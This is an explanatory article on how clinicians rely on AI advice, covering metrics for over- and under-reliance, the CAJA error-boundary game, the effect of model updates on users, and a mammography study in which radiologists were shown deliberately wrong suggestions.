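# How clinicians' understanding of an AI adviser affects whether they follow its wrong decisions

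## AI advice in clinical decisions and how reliance on it is counted

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) for advice on individual patients. Some systems mark suspicious patches on mammograms, others estimate how likely a patient is to return to hospital within thirty days, and large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, can propose a diagnosis from a written history. In most of these uses, a clinician (a doctor, nurse, radiographer or other health professional) reads the AI's advice and makes the decision. The benefit to the patient depends on both how often the AI is right and how the clinician responds to its advice, especially when that advice is wrong.

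An accurate AI does not guarantee accurate decisions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. In that trial, physicians with access to GPT-4, a 2023 language model, scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access to it gained little of its advantage. Sánchez also notes that an older instrument, such as a laboratory analyser, supplies a number for the clinician to interpret, whereas an AI system supplies an interpretation that the clinician has to weigh against their own.

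Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe AI-advised decision-making as a cycle of four steps. A case arrives. The AI, which may be mistaken, recommends an action. The human makes the decision by accepting or overriding the recommendation. A good or bad result follows, with the time and any other resources used counted against it. Their example is a doctor who must decide whether to place a patient in a special, expensive outpatient programme, with advice from software that predicts readmission to hospital. The doctor could learn from the results when to believe the advice, but in medicine results tend to come late or not at all. With a thirty-day prediction, the doctor waits up to a month, and if the patient did enter the programme, nobody learns what would have happened without it.

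### The terms

*The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) defines the psychological term "mental model" as the knowledge a person uses to describe, explain and predict some part of the world. The narrower mental model relevant here is the user's beliefs about when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues treat these beliefs as a rule that sorts cases by whether the user trusts the AI. The rule can differ from the AI's error boundary, the actual division between its right and wrong answers, partly because the doctor and the AI have different information. For example, the doctor may know that a patient does not take the prescribed tablets, while the AI may have the latest trend in the blood results.

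Familiarity means experience using a particular AI system. It differs from AI literacy, which is general knowledge of how such systems work and fail, and from clinical experience, which is practice at the medical task itself. A radiologist who has read scans for twenty years and taken a course in machine learning has no familiarity with a tool her hospital has just installed.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues showed 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers an AI's yes-or-no diagnoses of arm and hand X-rays. Students reported changing their minds after 32.7% of these diagnoses, and qualified radiographers after 19.3%. The groups differed in clinical experience, but neither was familiar with the AI, because the researchers had trained it themselves. Experience and familiarity may have opposite effects. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance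 on Technology*, published in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, cites 2012 work by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt in reporting that clinicians rely less on technology as their experience and confidence grow, but that growing used to the technology can make them less likely to doubt wrong output. The article calls the evidence on experience conflicting. On AI literacy, Sánchez's review includes a trial in which physicians with AI training still followed erroneous advice.

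Deference is giving the AI's answer more weight than one's own judgement, whether or not the AI is right. Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right or giving it less weight than its accuracy warrants. Earlier automation researchers called these misuse and disuse. Appropriate reliance avoids both. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that over-reliance is an act, not a feeling, which is why researchers can count it.

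Many such acts come from automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine failed to flag it. For example, a radiologist may overlook a tumour because the AI marked nothing on the scan. Over-reliance does not prove automation bias, though, because a clinician can check wrong advice carefully and still accept it when the case is hard.

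Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can disregard, override or reverse its output, and that they stay aware of automation bias. Whether this awareness helps them recognise a wrong answer is an empirical question.

### Eight outcomes for one case

To see how advice affected a decision, researchers need three records: the clinician's first answer without the AI, the AI's advice, and the final answer. Each is right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) named four of them in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. The table lists all eight, with invented counts for 100 X-rays that clinicians check for a broken bone. The AI is right on 80 of the X-rays, and the clinicians' first answers are right on 76.

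| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement, no measure of reliance | 60 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Agreement, no measure of reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance in the strict sense | 8 |
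| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Agreement, no measure of reliance | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Agreement, no measure of reliance | 0 |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four rows in which the clinician and the AI agree from the start. If a clinician sees a fracture, the AI also reports one and the clinician doesn't change the answer, nobody can tell whether the advice influenced the clinician's answer.

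Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, ten used an older scheme, and two used another. The older scheme ignores the first answer and counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. For the clinicians in the table, it gives an over-reliance rate of 60% (12 of the 20 X-rays with wrong advice), while the strict scheme gives 50% (8 of 16 correct first answers given up).

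The strict count includes only switches from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, so it misses some deference when a question has more than two possible answers. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 lay people tried to tell the common cold, influenza and dengue apart with an AI's help. Suppose a participant first chooses a cold, then switches to dengue on the AI's advice, and the patient has influenza. The participant has deferred to wrong advice, but the strict count excludes the case because the first answer was also wrong. Real diagnosis usually involves many more than three candidates, so the strict count will miss a good deal of deference there.

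### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues turn the four outcomes into two rates:

Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)

Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the clinician corrects when the AI is right. In the table it is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that the clinician keeps when the AI is wrong. In the table it is 8 out of 16, or 50%. The two measures need to be read together because a clinician who ignores the AI altogether scores 100% on relative self-reliance without detecting any of its errors, but 0% on relative AI reliance.

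Küper and colleagues (2025) tested dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. When the dermatologists were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, a relative self-reliance of 85.6%. When they were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance of 10.04%. They erred mainly by relying too little on the AI, since they missed 1,245 chances to correct a mistake and lost 82 correct answers.

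The same figures are a reason for caution about the high self-reliance score. The dermatologists gave up 14.4% of their correct answers after wrong advice, and adopted the AI's right answer in only 10% of the cases where they had been wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were no more likely to switch to a right answer than to a wrong one. Küper and colleagues also report that participants followed wrong advice less often than right advice. Both findings can be true if that comparison includes cases where the dermatologist and the AI agreed from the start, since two competent judges will agree more often on right answers than on wrong ones.

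Both rates depend on a first answer, and collecting one changes the situation, because in much real work the AI's output is already on the screen when the clinician opens the case. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note this in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* and add that people who have committed to an answer may anchor on it, which would make them look more independent than they are in practice. When the advice arrives with the case, researchers cannot observe a clinician giving up a correct answer and can only compare accuracy on the same cases with and without the AI. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments collected first answers. They also found that 20 of the 22 used lay people, so most of what this field knows about reliance does not come from professionals.

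### Team accuracy

The effect on patients depends on how all the cases add up:

Team accuracy = P(AI right) × P(final answer right, given AI right) + P(AI wrong) × P(final answer right, given AI wrong)

In the table, the clinicians are right on 76 of the 80 X-rays with correct advice (95%) and 8 of the 20 with wrong advice (40%). With the AI's advice, their overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the AI alone and 0.76 for the clinicians alone. If clinicians abandoned a correct answer on just four more of the X-rays with wrong advice, their accuracy on those X-rays would fall from 40% to 20%. The team's overall accuracy would then be 0.76 + 0.04 = 0.80, no better than the AI alone.

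A team that is right 84% of the time shows complementary performance if the human alone and the AI alone are each right less often. Schemmer and colleagues write this condition as P(H&AI) > max(P(H), P(AI)), where P is performance and H is the human. Schoeffer and colleagues use a weaker test, which requires only that the team beat the AI. If clinicians alone were right 90% of the time, the same team would still pass this test by beating the AI, but patients would do better with the AI switched off.

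A more accurate AI is also harder to improve on. Assume that clinicians decide correctly in 95% of the cases where the AI is right. To be more accurate overall than an AI that is right 80% of the time, they must also decide correctly in more than 20% of the cases where it is wrong. That threshold rises to 45% for an AI that is right 90% of the time, and to 95% for one that is right 95% of the time. As the AI's accuracy rises, clinicians have fewer errors to correct and more right advice that they could wrongly override, so they must judge very well when to override it.

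### Why agreement is not over-reliance

Two simpler measures are common in this research, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switches to the AI's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right.

The clinicians in the table end up agreeing with the AI on 88 X-rays, 76 where both are right and 12 where both are wrong. They initially disagreed with it on 36 and switched to its answer on 24 of those. A hypothetical second group starts with the same answers and gets the same AI advice, but corrects only 12 of the 20 mistakes where the AI was right and gives up 12 of the 16 correct answers where the AI was wrong. This group also ends up agreeing with the AI on 88 X-rays and switches on 24 of 36. But it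 finishes with 76 right answers, the same number as before the advice, and its rate of strict over-reliance is 75%, compared with 50% in the first group.

Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right 70% of the time and people accept 70% of its recommendations, final accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they accept. A hospital that logs how often its doctors accept the AI's suggestions therefore cannot tell whether they over-rely on it unless it also knows which suggestions were wrong.

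### Trust in a questionnaire and reliance in behaviour

In many studies, researchers ask clinicians how much they trust the AI. Trust is an attitude, an expectation that the adviser will help when the outcome is uncertain. People can rely on an adviser without trusting it, for example because they want to save time or reduce workload, as Ibrahim and colleagues mention. A clinician may also trust a system in general but reject its answer for a particular patient.

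Trust in an AI adviser correlates only modestly with reliance on its advice. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (2026) tested a questionnaire on 146 people whose first decision about how urgently a patient needed care differed from the AI's. Trust scores correlated with reliance at r = 0.35, accounting for about 12% of the variation. Two older questionnaires had weaker correlations, at 0.24 and 0.07. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation was higher, at r = 0.425, or about 18% of the variation. Trust scores therefore give some information about behaviour, but far too little to replace measuring it directly. These correlations also concern following advice in general, so they do not show whether people with more trust follow *wrong* advice more often.

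Clinicians, too, can report less trust in an AI and still follow its wrong advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants judged written patient cases with AI recommendations. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Rainey and colleagues found that trust fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5, among both students and qualified radiographers, over three examinations with an AI that was right on 12 of 21. When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy still dropped from 59% before any AI feedback to 49% after its diagnosis, based on only 53 final decisions.

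Clinical studies that measure trust in AI usually do so with questionnaires. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 140 studies, found that 57 measured trust and that 41 of those relied mainly on self-reports. Self-reports can show whether clinicians feel wary of an AI, but to find out whether clinicians resist its errors, researchers have to give them wrong advice and record what they decide.

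## A game that tests whether people learn when an AI errs

Bansal and colleagues gave people an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong, in a game that otherwise had little in common with a clinic. The players had no patients and no expertise. The adviser's mistakes followed a hidden rule, and players earned money by working it out. The game ran on CAJA, an open-source platform the researchers built to study how people learn which of an AI's answers to reject.

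### What makes an error boundary hard to learn

Formally, the error boundary is a function f that takes a case x and the AI's recommendation h(x), and returns "true" if the recommendation is right and "false" if it is wrong. The user's mental model is a function m that returns "true" when the user trusts the AI. Its input is only x′, the features of the case that the user can see. Over-reliance occurs where m is true and f is false, and under-reliance where m is false and f is true.

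Bansal and colleagues describe the AI's errors with short logical formulas. The smallest piece of a formula is a literal, which is one feature with one value, such as "age = old". Literals joined by "and" make a conjunction, and a formula can contain several conjunctions joined by "or". In their patient example, a model that predicts readmission to hospital errs on these patients:

(age = old and blood pressure = high) or (age = young and blood pressure = low)

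A doctor who uses this model has to remember two kinds of patient it gets wrong, and neither age nor blood pressure is a warning sign on its own. If the model erred only on young patients with low blood pressure, she would have to remember just one kind, and the error boundary would be more parsimonious, meaning simpler to state.

Stochasticity is the degree to which the formula fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model is wrong for every young patient with low blood pressure and right for everyone else, the boundary is non-stochastic. If it is wrong for only 90% of those young patients, the doctor will sometimes override good advice even when she knows the rule. Some of this noise arises because no model predicts the outcome perfectly, and some because developers prefer simpler models that get a few borderline cases wrong. It can also come from information the user cannot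 see. If the model errs only on young patients with low blood pressure who take a certain drug, and the doctor's screen does not show the drug, the errors among young patients with low blood pressure will look random to her.

Task dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case. More features mean more rules to consider. If every feature has two possible values, three features allow 12 conjunctions of two literals, and ten allow 180.

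### Marvin and the payoffs

Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes came down an assembly line, and the player had to say whether each one was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. The player could accept it or press a "Compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. After every round, the player saw the result and the money. The researchers had decided at random which objects were defective, so players couldn't get better at spotting defects and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

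The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Bansal and colleagues hired 25 for each condition, then dropped those whose performance was in the bottom quartile to remove careless workers. That leaves about 19 per condition if the losses were spread evenly across conditions. The filter is a problem because it uses the same scores that the study set out to measure. It could also have removed workers who tried hard but never found the rule, so the remaining workers probably show more learning than the full group did.

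Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice lost 16. If p is the probability that Marvin is right about an object, the average gain from accepting is:

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

This is positive only if p is above 0.8. Accepting one wrong answer cancels the gain from accepting four right ones. The researchers chose this imbalance to imitate high-stakes decisions. A player who always accepted the advice of an adviser that is right three times out of four would lose an average of one cent a round.

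### What the workers learned

Bansal and colleagues tracked simple regret, the gap between what a worker earned in a round and what a player who knew the error boundary would have earned. On average, this gap shrank as the game went on. Early losses were largest when Marvin was wrong, because workers had not yet learned when to override it.

One worker's log illustrates how this happened. Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker started to override Marvin on those but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones, and lost more money. She learned to override those too, then made a mistake on another small red circle before she finally treated all small circles alike. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45. For much of the game her rule was too narrow, which led her to over-rely on Marvin. A rule that is too broad, such as distrusting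 all small objects, leads to under-reliance. The error boundary in this game was an easy one, with two literals, three visible features and no noise.

Scores were lower when the boundary had two conjunctions instead of one, and they generally fell as the number of visible features rose. The researchers gave workers boundaries of the same form but with different features, such as red squares for one worker and blue circles for another, so that an eye-catching feature would not skew the comparison.

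For a given number of features, scores rose when the conjunction contained more literals, even though a longer formula is by definition less parsimonious. Bansal and colleagues explain that the errors became more specific. People may do better with an AI that fails in one narrow, well-marked group of cases than with one whose failures are quick to describe but cover many cases.

The researchers then added noise. In the table, an object is "inside" the boundary if it fits the formula for Marvin's errors. The last two columns show the payoffs applied to each condition.

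| Error rate inside | Error rate outside | Average gain from accepting inside | Average gain from accepting outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

In the first three conditions, Marvin's errors were one-sided, occurring only inside the boundary, and the share of workers who made the best choice rose over time towards 100%. More noise still made learning harder. When the error rate inside the boundary was 70%, fewer than half of the workers trusted Marvin in some rounds when it was right. In the last condition, the errors were two-sided, and the share of best choices stayed near 50%.

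Bansal and colleagues read this as evidence that people struggle to learn a boundary with errors on both sides. The payoffs may be another reason. Outside the boundary Marvin was right 85% of the time and the break-even point was 80%, so a worker who always pressed Compute there gave up only about 1 cent a round. Workers would also have found it hard to learn that accepting was profitable. After 100 rounds outside the boundary, even a worker who had recorded every result could estimate Marvin's accuracy there only with a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, when the true figure was 5 points above break-even. But accepting inside the boundary still cost 13 cents a round, as much as in the one-sided condition with the same error rate. Weak incentives can therefore explain why workers might stop accepting Marvin's advice outside the boundary, but not why any would keep accepting it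 inside.

### Expectations that people bring to the AI

People can learn to spot an AI's errors from one visible cue, even an imperfect one. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answers with its stated confidence and asked them to judge whether each answer was right, giving immediate feedback. The AI was right half the time, and even an ideal observer could have judged only 97% of its answers correctly. In the group whose AI was overconfident, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. A fourth group, whose AI was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was high, reached only 69%, and 44% of that group never learned to judge the answers well, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. The reversed rule was no more complicated than the normal one, but it contradicted what people expected of a confident adviser.

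CAJA's workers had little reason to expect Marvin to fail on small circles rather than large squares. People do have expectations about real AI systems, and Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, found a way to measure them. They used item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In the standard version, the number of correct answers depends on ability minus difficulty, plus some noise:

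x = f(a − d)

Here x is the score, a is ability, d is difficulty, and f turns the difference into a whole number of correct answers. Kelly and colleagues applied the same equation to the scores that people *predicted* for an AI or another person, to infer how much ability people attributed to each.

In the study, 203 Mechanical Turk workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. Workers who didn't see the true scores rated the AI 3.0 questions better than themselves on average, and another person only 0.8 better. Feedback narrowed the gap between ratings of AIs and people, but after all 16 sets, workers still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 questions above equally accurate people. The AIs were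 language models available in January 2023. Today's would score far higher on trivia, so people may no longer overrate them.

A statistical model with a separate ability for each topic fitted the workers' estimates better than one with a single general ability, so workers did notice that the AI was better at some topics than at others. But they expected its abilities across topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's. When the weaker AIs scored badly in the first round, workers lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low. A clinician who made the same assumption might see an AI fail on wrist fractures and start doubting it on hips, where it is good, or might keep trusting it on wrists because its overall record is good.

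Asking people what they believe doesn't always show whether they have learned. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people saw whether an AI was right and then reported how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, the reported belief did not change. Some participants may have learned nothing from the result, while others may have shifted a little and given the same round number as before. CAJA avoids that ambiguity by recording what people do with the next piece of advice, though it doesn't reveal why they do it.

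Many users also expect tasks that are easy for people to be easy for an AI, but this is often untrue of current systems. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that the value of such a system depends on both its average quality and whether users can find the areas where it is reliable. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether failures on easy tasks put people off more than failures on hard ones. In their study, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

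More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. That is a drop of less than a quarter, although the tool's success rate in the demonstration fell from 90% to 50%. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance, but participants did report lower expectations of AI's performance after errors on easy tasks. These averages do not show whether participants avoided the tool on the particular diagrams where it had failed, which is the kind of learning CAJA measures. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors conference paper, points out that few studies compare error patterns directly.

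### When an update moves the errors

What a user learns about an AI's errors applies to the version they learned it from. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied what happens when the developer replaces that version. Their workshop paper on the same work, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who uses a readmission predictor that is right 95% of the time. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a new version that is right 98% of the time but errs on elderly patients.

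Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients. The old version is wrong on 50 of them, but she knows exactly where it errs and decides all 50 cases correctly herself. The new version is wrong on 20, all of them elderly, and she accepts its advice on every one. She therefore makes 20 more mistakes with the new version, even though the AI makes 30 fewer.

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues borrow the term for an AI update that makes no new errors, and they measure how close an update comes with a compatibility score:

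Compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

A score of 1 means no new errors. In the example above, the score is 930 ÷ 950, or about 98%. Even a high score can mislead, because it counts all new errors equally, while the ones that hurt the doctor are on patients where she has stopped checking. The researchers also define compatibility with a single user. An update is *locally* compatible if it stays right wherever that user trusted the old version and the old version was right. This is less strict than requiring no new errors, since it allows them on cases where the user did not trust the AI. But a developer with thousands of users can hardly track what each of them trusts, so the general score is more practical.

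To test how an update affects people, researchers ran the CAJA game for 150 rounds and, after the 75th, raised the accuracy of Marvin, its AI adviser, from 80% to 85%. The error boundary, which defines the cases Marvin gets wrong, stayed the same for one group. For a second group it shrank, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so workers could still trust Marvin wherever they had learned to. For a third group it included new errors. Workers with the compatible update did better than workers with no update. Those with the incompatible update did worse than workers who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn the boundary again. Their performance dropped at the change and later stabilised. In a hospital, such a drop would affect patients, and *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes the period of relearning as a health and safety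 risk for that reason.

Ordinary retraining can produce plenty of new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital from 200 patients' records and then trained a replacement on 5,000. The replacement was better overall, with its area under the ROC curve (a measure of how well it separates patients who die from those who survive) rising from 0.68 to 0.77. Its compatibility score was 0.40, so it got wrong 60% of the cases that the old model had got right. The researchers' remedy is to change what the training rewards:

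New loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

Dissonance is an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right, and λ sets its weight. With a moderate weight, the new version became more compatible and lost little accuracy. At higher weights, developers had to give up accuracy for compatibility.

Hospitals often use risk models to rank patients rather than sort them into yes and no. For these models, *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) proposes a version of the score that compares patients in pairs. It measures how often the new model ranks a pair correctly when the old one did. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) used records of 78,475 emergency visits to simulate adding laboratory results to a model that predicts hospital admission. The updated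 model identified more of the admitted patients overall. But its list of the 20% of patients at highest risk included only 4.2% of the admitted patients who had not yet had laboratory tests, compared with 18.8% for a model retrained on the old data alone. Setting separate alert thresholds for patients with and without tests repaired most or all of the loss. No clinicians took part, but a doctor who had learned to rely on the list to identify sick patients before their test results came back would get no warning that it now identified far fewer of them.

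### From the assembly line to the clinic

CAJA shows that people can learn an AI's error boundary from experience, but that they follow wrong advice while they are learning. The effects of complexity, noise and updates probably apply to clinicians too, because they arise from how much a person has to notice and remember. The game is a less reliable guide to how fast clinicians learn, because it differs from a clinic in ways that could make learning either faster or slower.

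The workers knew nothing about the task, so they could avoid a wrong answer only by recognising the kind of case in which Marvin failed. A radiologist can also look at the scan and see that the answer is wrong. Task knowledge may also help people learn when the AI errs. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), 45 people decided which machine-translated French sentences to send to a professional translator. The translation errors were real. People with fluent or intermediate French made better choices with practice, while those with only basic French made worse ones, by the same regret measure that Bansal and colleagues use. The groups had only 13 to 18 members each, so the comparison is rough. Participants were quickest to react to translations that looked incomplete, and slowest to learn that the system was weaker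 on some topics than others. Clinicians may likewise catch an odd-looking answer sooner than a plausible wrong one.

A clinician also has no equivalent of the game's Compute button, which was always right. Because players had that button, it made sense for them to reject an adviser that was right 75% of the time. A doctor who is right in only 70% of similar cases would do better to follow that adviser, if she must rely on one or the other and both kinds of mistake do equal harm. She therefore has to know where the AI fails and how often she is right herself in the same cases.

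The game helped players most through its feedback, which was immediate, certain and complete. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such feedback matters. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for a particular answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21%. Without that information, practice did not teach them which chatbot to believe, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

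Clinicians often work without such feedback, and patients' outcomes are a slow and incomplete substitute. An accurate AI also makes fewer errors for them to learn from. In 75 rounds with an 80% accurate Marvin, a CAJA worker could see about 15 mistakes. A clinician whose AI is right 95% of the time would need 300 cases to see that many, and 1,500 if she learned the correct answer in only one case in five. Telling her in advance where the AI fails would let her avoid its errors sooner, if the developer knows where it fails and she acts on the warning.

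## Radiologists shown deliberately wrong mammogram suggestions

Unlike the players in Bansal and colleagues' game, a radiologist can judge the case without the AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how far that ability protects radiologists from wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays), each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had actually supplied the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them deliberately wrong.

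Planting errors gives researchers more wrong suggestions to study. If an AI were wrong on one case in twenty, 27 radiologists reading 40 mammograms each would see only 54 wrong suggestions in total. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, they saw 324. The researchers also know which suggestions are wrong and can choose the size and direction of each error. The drawback is that no real system made these errors.

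### The BI-RADS scale

The suggestions used the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, or BI-RADS, the standard scale for recording how suspicious a breast image looks.

| Category | Meaning | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assessment incomplete | More images |
| 1 | Nothing abnormal | Routine screening |
| 2 | Benign finding | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Repeat imaging after a short interval |
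| 4 | Suspicious | Biopsy |
| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | Biopsy |
| 6 | Cancer already proved by biopsy | Treatment |

A mammogram's category helps doctors decide what to do next, though it is not a diagnosis, as RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* points out. Some mistakes therefore matter much more than others. Wrongly raising a mammogram from category 3 to 4 may lead to a needless biopsy, while wrongly lowering one from 4 to 3 may leave a cancer undiagnosed for months. Confusing 1 with 2 changes nothing for the patient. An accuracy figure that counts only right and wrong categories does not show these differences.

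### What the radiologists did

The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines Dratsch and colleagues' results with each group's size and experience, which come from Hall (2023), *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Group | Radiologists | Average mammography experience | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
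|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups performed almost equally well. Someone with five months of mammography experience would not normally match someone with nearly eleven years, so the novices were probably relying heavily on the suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists correctly rated between two and three of the 12 mammograms on average, and the very experienced ones between five and six. The figure for the very experienced group is the least certain because it comes from only 60 readings by five people.

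Inexperienced radiologists were also the most influenced by suggested categories that were too high. In these cases, their average score on the researchers' measure of bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 in the middle group and 1.2 among the very experienced. In a clinic, rating mammograms too high would lead to unnecessary follow-up and biopsies.

Hall reports that the inexperienced group gave the AI's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own ratings a two. A person who believes both has good reason to defer to the AI. This suggests that the novices went wrong at least partly because of what they believed about the AI, and not only because they failed to look at the image.

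### What the comparison leaves open

The experiment did not measure the radiologists' accuracy without AI suggestions, a limitation that Hall says the researchers acknowledged. It therefore cannot separate how much correct suggestions helped from how much wrong ones hurt. If the inexperienced group would have scored 55% alone (an invented figure), correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 25 percentage points, to 79.7%, and wrong ones lowered it by about 35, to 19.8%. Sánchez writes that accuracy "fell" from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong, which is easy to misread as a fall from the radiologists' normal performance.

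The study also seems to have used different mammograms for the right and wrong suggestions. In their abstract, Dratsch and colleagues describe wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 mammograms, and they don't mention a second version in which other radiologists saw those 12 with right suggestions. If the 12 were harder to read, part of the gap in accuracy would have appeared without any advice. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the inexperienced group's 19.8% is no better than blind guessing among five categories, but the gap's exact size is somewhat doubtful.

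The opening run of ten right suggestions gave the radiologists a favourable mental model of a system that was about to become much less reliable. An AI that is right 70% of the time gets ten in a row right less than 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). A radiologist who concluded from this start that the system was better than 70% accurate was reasoning well from misleading evidence. Dratsch and colleagues mention no group that went without the opening run, so its effect is unknown. A study could measure it by starting half of the radiologists directly on the mixed set.

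Later researchers have tried to change radiologists' expectations in other ways, with little success. For *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, including Dratsch, collected 2,760 ratings from 92 radiologists. Eight of every 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories. In one part of the study, radiologists first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both, or watched no video. All four groups tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, a simulated study of lung scans, the type of introductory tutorial made no significant difference to radiologists' assessments either. Neither result shows that the opening run of correct suggestions was harmless, because a video or tutorial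 is weaker evidence of an AI's reliability than ten correct answers in a row.

### From 30% errors to a real clinic

Sánchez objects that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' ratings had no consequences for anyone. The error rate greatly affects overall accuracy. If the figures in the table hold for the 40 test mammograms, the inexperienced group was right on about 62% of them and the very experienced group on 71%. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 70%. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong, and the radiologists had responded to right and wrong suggestions as before, the two groups would have scored about 77% and 80%.

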